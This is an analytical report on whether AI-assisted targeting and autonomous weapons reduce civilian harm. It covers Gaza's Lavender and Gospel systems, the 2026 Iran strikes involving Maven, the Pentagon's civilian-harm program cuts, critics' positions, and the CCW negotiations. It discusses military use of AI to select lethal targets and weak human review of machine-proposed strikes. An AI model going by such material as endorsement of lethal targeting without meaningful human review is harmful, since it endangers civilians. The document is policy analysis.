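Lewis and Ilachinski recommend tracking both the amount of civilian harm and how often strikes cause it, because one can rise while the other falls. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes that kill an average of two civilians each, or 200 in total, and new software halves that average. If the army still carries out 100 strikes, 100 civilians die. If the software also helps it find and approve more targets, so that it carries out 300 strikes, 300 civilians die, which is 50% more than before. In this example, the software reduces total deaths only if the army carries out fewer than 200 strikes.

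Extra strikes could still save lives if they shortened the war or replaced something worse, such as shelling a district. But that is a separate claim, which a fall in deaths per strike cannot prove.

### Gaza

Israel's army reported hitting 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of its war in Gaza in 2023. It had hit between 5,000 and 6,000 in the 51-day war of 2014, so the daily pace roughly quadrupled. One of the systems involved, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. The army itself has publicized it as a way to produce targets quickly.

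In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 on a second system, Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a check of a sample had found it right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had no real connection to a militant group. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man. The officers also said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant.

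The army replied that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law. Outsiders can't settle the dispute over how carefully officers reviewed the names, because the evidence consists of anonymous testimony and an official denial.

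The New York Times supported part of the account in December 2024, when it reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day. The newspaper also reported that the army often estimated how many people were in a building from mobile phone use across the neighborhood, without watching the building. This was a crude version of the kind of automated estimate the United States had recommended, and commanders used it alongside a much higher limit on acceptable civilian deaths.

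Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead by the end of November 2025. Its figures do not separate civilians from fighters, and nobody has published how many died in strikes that began with an AI recommendation. The war shows that AI-assisted targeting can coincide with very heavy loss of life, but not how many people would have died without the software.

### Iran

The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days of the 2026 war, about 340 a day, according to a White House count that Klare cites. The Decoder reported that Maven, which has Claude built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said AI tools sift data in seconds so leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The White House maintained that it struck only legitimate military targets, while news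 organizations reported damage to civilian facilities. Officers are supposed to review each target before a strike, but Jack Shanahan, the general who first directed Project Maven, warned of "short-circuiting critical human review", as Albergotti reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

The worst known error came on the first day, 28 February, when a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead vary, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports at least 175, including scores of children. The building had once belonged to a neighboring Revolutionary Guards base. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the matter was under investigation and that "we never target civilians". Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role.

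Most of the public evidence suggests that the mistake came from old information. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarizes. Albergotti's sources, who were former officials and people familiar with the campaign, thought the compound had probably been on a target list that Central Command had compiled over decades. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. However, according to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment was that the school was on an AI-generated list that people did not supervise adequately, though he too calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Maven may therefore have passed on a mistake that people had made years earlier, and the public evidence does not show that AI caused it.

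Better use of AI might have prevented the strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings. Software that compares old and new images, which Lewis and Ilachinski had proposed four years earlier, could have flagged the site for review. Albergotti reports that US reviewers could request such a comparison, but that it was unclear whether anyone had. The case supports the US argument that AI can improve awareness of civilians, but it also shows that the US military had the technology and may not have used it for that purpose.

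In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had aimed the missile at the school building, not at the base. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, Anzalone reported in *UN Report* (2026). If the attackers mistook the building for a military one, as US officials' accounts imply, the error was in identifying the target, not in the missile's accuracy. Even an honest mistake can break the law if the attacker skipped feasible checks, and Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that this had happened.

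According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the military completed the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week of the strike, and these indicated that the United States was responsible, but months later commanders had not ordered the third stage, a standard intelligence review. In October 2026 the Pentagon was planning to withhold its report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

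### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programs

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better. The plan called for specialist staff, a shared data system and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress also required by law. DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives, and that the data system was on course to start in October 2025.

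That February, Pentagon and Army officials proposed major changes to the program. The defense secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but the department acted as though he had. It stopped funding the data system, its steering committee no longer met, and many of the specialists left or moved to other work. By the end of September 2025, the department had not fully achieved any of the 11 objectives. In May 2025, it asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the Center, according to Army Times (2026). The Intercept (2026) reported that the Center shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year.

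The inspector general warned that the department might no longer be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy replied that reviews were under way, and did not agree that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance. Joint Staff and command officials told the inspectors that the cuts also reduced readiness and increased the risk to US personnel and missions. The United States had described this convergence of military and humanitarian interests in 2018, but the programs were still cut.

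On the day of the inspector general's report, Cooper said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on Iranian schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept. The canceled data system could have helped. The Pentagon has been developing an AI assistant to speed up civilian-harm assessments, The Intercept reported in July. The assistant might let a staff of nine assess more cases, but it would not have the shared records that the department stopped paying for.

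## How the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and the Campaign answered

None of the main critics of the 2018 US paper appears to have answered it point by point. The paper is dated 28 March, less than two weeks before the expert group met. The ICRC's paper for the meeting is dated 3 April and reports on a discussion held the previous August. Human Rights Watch had made its legal case years earlier. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots spoke on the last day of the meeting, but mainly to set out its own demand. All three were responding to the general claim that autonomy would spare civilians, so their arguments sometimes did not address what the United States had said. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British disarmament group, came closer to a direct reply, though he was criticizing a principle that states drafted later in 2018.

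### The ICRC on ethics and control

In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the ICRC wrote that the main ethical argument for autonomous weapons was that their precision and reliability might bring better respect for the law and fewer humanitarian harms. It added that, as with any weapon, the results would depend on their design and use.

It answered with objections that would stand even if the technology worked perfectly. It argued that people should be involved enough in a decision to kill that the weapon's actions follow directly from their intentions. They are also morally responsible for the decision and cannot hand that responsibility to a machine. Finally, how someone is killed matters as well as whether they are killed, and on this view killing a person selected by a computer process offends human dignity.

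The dignity objection is the hardest to weigh against lives saved. Gunners often shell a map reference without knowing who is there, so their victims receive no individual consideration either. Defenders of the objection can reply that a person still chose that place at that moment. But if an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians, the people it spared would have had a moral claim to be spared. An appeal to dignity does not settle how many extra deaths would be acceptable to keep a person in the decision.

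US delegates had already responded to such arguments before the 2018 paper, in a statement on "LAWS and Human Rights/Ethics". They accepted that the talks should take up moral issues but insisted on separating ethical considerations from legal requirements. That is a sound point about current law but a weaker objection to a new treaty because, as the ICRC noted, ethical judgments have often led states to write new limits on weapons.

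The ICRC also has a legal objection. In March 2019 the ICRC told the expert group that with autonomous weapons, combatants lose the ability to make the "context-specific judgments" that IHL requires. The ICRC (2021) then recommended new binding rules:

1. Prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
2. Prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people.
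3. Restrict all others, through limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present, and through human supervision that allows someone to step in and switch the weapon off.

The third recommendation does not rule out machines that attack objects, so the ICRC is not asking for the total ban that the United States argued against in paragraph 40. The ICRC wants limits because users of these weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck" (*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). This description fits C-RAM well enough but not a laser-guided bomb, whose crew has picked the target, and most of the US examples of accurate weapons are closer to the bomb.

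### Human Rights Watch and the judgments of war

*Losing Humanity* (2012), which Human Rights Watch published with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, gives an example of how a robot could fail to distinguish civilians from combatants. A frightened mother runs toward a soldier, shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. A human soldier could recognize her fear and the children's game, but a robot might detect one person running at it and two more with weapons. Better cameras would not solve the problem, since the robot would have to work out what the people intend. The report also argues that proportionality judgments depend on circumstances too varied for anyone to program in advance.

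The report was partly an answer to Arkin, who had proposed a robot that would apply the laws of war itself. Human Rights Watch accepted that a robot feels no anger or fear but pointed out that it also lacks compassion, which can stop a soldier from killing civilians. Wareham, who worked for Human Rights Watch and coordinated the Campaign, was still disputing the comparison eight years later in a Boston Globe article, *Robots Aren't Better Soldiers than Humans* (2020). Neither side can prove its point from how real robots have behaved in combat. Arkin could cite survey evidence of abuses by human soldiers, but that evidence does not show that a machine would do better.

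The US position is that IHL binds people and that an autonomous weapon need not make legal judgments any more than a rifle does, so this position does not depend on how that argument is resolved. The United States wrote in its August 2018 paper on human-machine interaction that the key issue is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. On this view, the robot in the toy-gun example need not understand the children, but the commander must know that it can't and must not send it where children are likely to be.

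This answers much of the 2012 argument, but it requires the commander to judge a strike before knowing its circumstances. Suppose a commander launches a weapon that will search a district for one tank and destroy it. There is a 90% chance it finds the tank in open country, where no civilians would die, and a 10% chance it finds the tank beside a clinic, where 20 would. The expected harm at launch is two civilian deaths, which the commander might reasonably consider proportionate. That judgment would permit the strike even if the tank turned out to be beside the clinic, where an officer who could see it might well refuse to fire.

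A commander could protect a clinic by keeping the weapon away from it or by choosing a weapon that looks for bystanders before it strikes. Keeping the weapon away works only if the commander knows about the clinic. Having the weapon look for bystanders gives software part of the proportionality assessment, which Human Rights Watch says software cannot do. The disagreement is therefore largely about how far ahead, and over how wide an area, a commander can make these judgments. The ICRC would address this by limiting the duration and area of a weapon's use. The Pentagon partly agrees, since it sets its own time limit on autonomous attacks.

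Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that victims of an unlawful strike by an autonomous weapon might find nobody to hold responsible. A robot cannot commit a crime, because it has no criminal intent, and its commander and programmer may have had no reason to expect the strike. In the United States, legal immunities for the military and its contractors would also block most civil suits.

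The United States answers that people remain responsible for deciding to use the weapon, and that the system logs it proposed in 2019 would make their decisions easier to investigate. Logs would help to show what the operator knew, but if everyone had behaved reasonably, there would still be nobody to blame. US Central Command, for example, found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003. Ordinary weapons also cause accidents for which nobody is to blame, so this gap in responsibility is not unique to autonomous weapons, but it would widen if machines took over more of the decisions that people now make.

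By 2025 Human Rights Watch was also concerned with policing. Its report *A Hazard to Human Rights*, published shortly before the UN General Assembly's consultations on autonomous weapons that May, argued that such weapons would threaten the rights to life, privacy and peaceful assembly. The 2018 paper does not address this argument because it deals only with war. Police may generally use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, so a weapon accurate enough for a battlefield could still be unlawful at a demonstration.

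### Meaningful human control

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) wanted a rule based on human control rather than on how well machines perform. Its closing statement to the April meeting called for meaningful human control over target selection and engagement "for each individual attack", and for a prohibition on weapons that operate without it.

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It argued in August 2018 that no single level suits every weapon and situation, and that a machine may perform some functions better than a person. Its phrase could permit a weapon that picks its own targets if commanders had good reason to trust it in that setting, while the Campaign's phrase, "meaningful human control", could not. But "meaningful" is also vague. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) said the term's "constructive ambiguity" had helped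 states talk to one another, and then tried to define it more precisely for a possible new CCW protocol.

They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of scientists and other scholars that belongs to the Campaign. ICRAC's chair, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, had given the April meeting a scale of control. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, distinguished five levels:

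1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software picks a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software picks a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. Software picks a target and attacks without any human involvement.

Sharkey considered the first level of control, in which a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack, ideal. He considered the second, in which a computer lists targets and a person chooses among them, acceptable if the person has time to deliberate. He distrusted the third, in which the computer selects a target and a person approves it, because people tend to approve whatever a computer proposes. The reported 20-second checks of Lavender's targets in Gaza are an example of such approval. Patriot's automatic mode in 2003 was at the fourth level, in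 which the computer selects a target and a person has only a limited time to veto the attack.

ICRAC also argued that a ban would not impede beneficial AI. In its statement, the Campaign explains that a treaty could avoid this by defining the prohibited weapons by the functions of selecting and engaging targets, which would leave civilian autonomy alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, since it restricts toxic chemicals according to their purpose and lets industry keep using many of them. Software that helps a car avoid pedestrians could likewise remain legal even if a treaty forbade its use to choose whom to shoot. Verification would be harder, since a software update might turn a permitted weapon into a prohibited one, but that is a different objection from the one in paragraph 40.

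### Would a treaty forbid the US examples?

The table applies two proposals to the main examples in the 2018 paper. Neither the Campaign nor the ICRC sorted them this way.

| Example | Campaign's rule (2018) | ICRC's recommendations (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destruct mechanisms | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Video analysis and damage-estimation software | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Laser-guided bomb | Allowed | Unaffected |
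| AMRAAM, fired at a chosen aircraft | Allowed | Unaffected |
| Small Diameter Bomb II | Allowed if the crew assigns the target; doubtful if the bomb searches for one | Restricted when the bomb searches |
| CBU-105 | Doubtful | Restricted, especially near civilians |
| C-RAM | Doubtful | Allowed with limits and supervision |

The doubtful cases depend on what counts as an "individual attack". When a crew decides to bomb a column of tanks, a person has controlled the attack if the whole bombing counts as one, but not if each vehicle that a skeet hits is a separate attack. The same question arises with C-RAM, which a crew switches on before any shell is in the air. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make strong human control the default and allow internationally agreed exceptions, for instance one for weapons that defend against incoming munitions, which would cover C-RAM.

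Most of the benefits the United States described would therefore remain possible under either proposal. The clearest exception is a hypothetical system in its 2019 paper that targets enemy forces entering an area. If those forces were on foot, the ICRC's second recommendation would forbid the system, even if the commander's alternative was a less discriminating artillery barrage. The two sides conflict on this point, and the US case would be strongest if such a system existed and had a good record.

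### Guiding principle (h)

The US argument influenced the expert group's agreed principles. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists ten possible guiding principles. Principle (g) was that states should consider using emerging technologies in the area of LAWS "in upholding compliance with IHL" and other legal obligations. It became principle (h) after states added one on human-machine interaction, and CCW members adopted the resulting list of eleven in November 2019. The principle is weaker than paragraph 40, since states can consider a technology and then reject it, and it contains no objection to a ban.

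Moyes criticized even this weaker text. He argued that commanders do not need new technology to comply with the law, because they can already comply by not attacking. If they can't tell whether a building is a barracks or a school, the lawful course is to hold fire. He also objected to the word "upholding". A promise to *improve* compliance would raise the question of what was wrong with it before, while "upholding" lets states praise a technology for helping them comply without admitting that they now fall short.

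Moyes's first point is right about deliberate choices, but compliance also depends on what people know. Planners who wrongly believe that a school is a barracks see no reason to hold fire, and software that flagged a new playground wall could give them one. The duty to take feasible precautions can also grow as better tools become available. Moyes's second point is harder to answer. The 2018 paper discusses reducing casualties at length but barely mentions violations by the forces that would use the technology, so it gives no baseline for judging whether compliance had improved.

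In September 2020 the United States tried to turn the principle into a program of work. *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) proposed that the group begin by "cataloging examples" of ways to reduce risks to civilians, and suggested the same five kinds of measure as the 2018 paper. A catalogue could have been useful if states had entered failures as well as successes, with casualty figures where they had them. A list of examples alone would have repeated the weakness of the 2018 paper, which presented the CBU-105 without its record in Yemen.

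### The US position after 2020

The United States still opposed a treaty but became more willing to accept other rules. In 2017 it had considered even a voluntary code of conduct premature, but in December 2021 it proposed one. Later that month it was among the states that blocked progress toward binding measures at the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, according to The Japan Times (2021). The humanitarian argument still appears in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text the United States launched in 2023. In language close to principle (h), the declaration asks states to consider how military AI could improve their implementation of IHL and the protection of civilians.

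On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted by consensus a set of non-binding elements for a possible instrument, covering the characteristics of LAWS, human judgment and control, risk reduction and accountability. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript, the US delegate had said the day before that the draft dealt well with the need to identify prohibitions and to regulate other systems, and that the remaining work was to state the law accurately. This position was more accommodating than paragraph 40, which had rejected a ban on the technology altogether.

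Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that states including Russia and the United States had insisted on changes that weakened the compromise text. The final version dropped the reference to ethical considerations, the terms "predictability" and "reliability", and any mention of international law beyond IHL. These cuts removed much of what the ICRC had argued for since 2018, and all mention of the human rights law on which Human Rights Watch had relied in 2025. According to the group's chair, the risk measures still required that people be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects, which preserved part of the ICRC's first recommendation. In a working paper for that session, the ICRC (2026) had judged that an earlier draft captured much of the group's discussion but that a binding treaty would need several more elements.

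### The 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported the Campaign's count of 130 countries in favor of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including Israel, Russia and the United States. The CCW decides by consensus, so the opposing countries could block the instrument.

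On 21 November, a day after the conference was due to end, governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft them. They did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. On the opening day, Edwards had reported that the United States was likely to oppose negotiations on a binding treaty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument.

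It is unclear from published accounts of the conference whether US delegates repeated the humanitarian argument there. They had not made it at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another machine transcript. The United States asked for a mandate of several years, more time to work out how IHL applies, and voluntary exchanges about how states implement it. Russia's delegate instead claimed "big advantages" that could reduce harm, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. India, which also wanted the talks to continue, warned against stigmatizing emerging technologies, as the United States had in paragraph 40.
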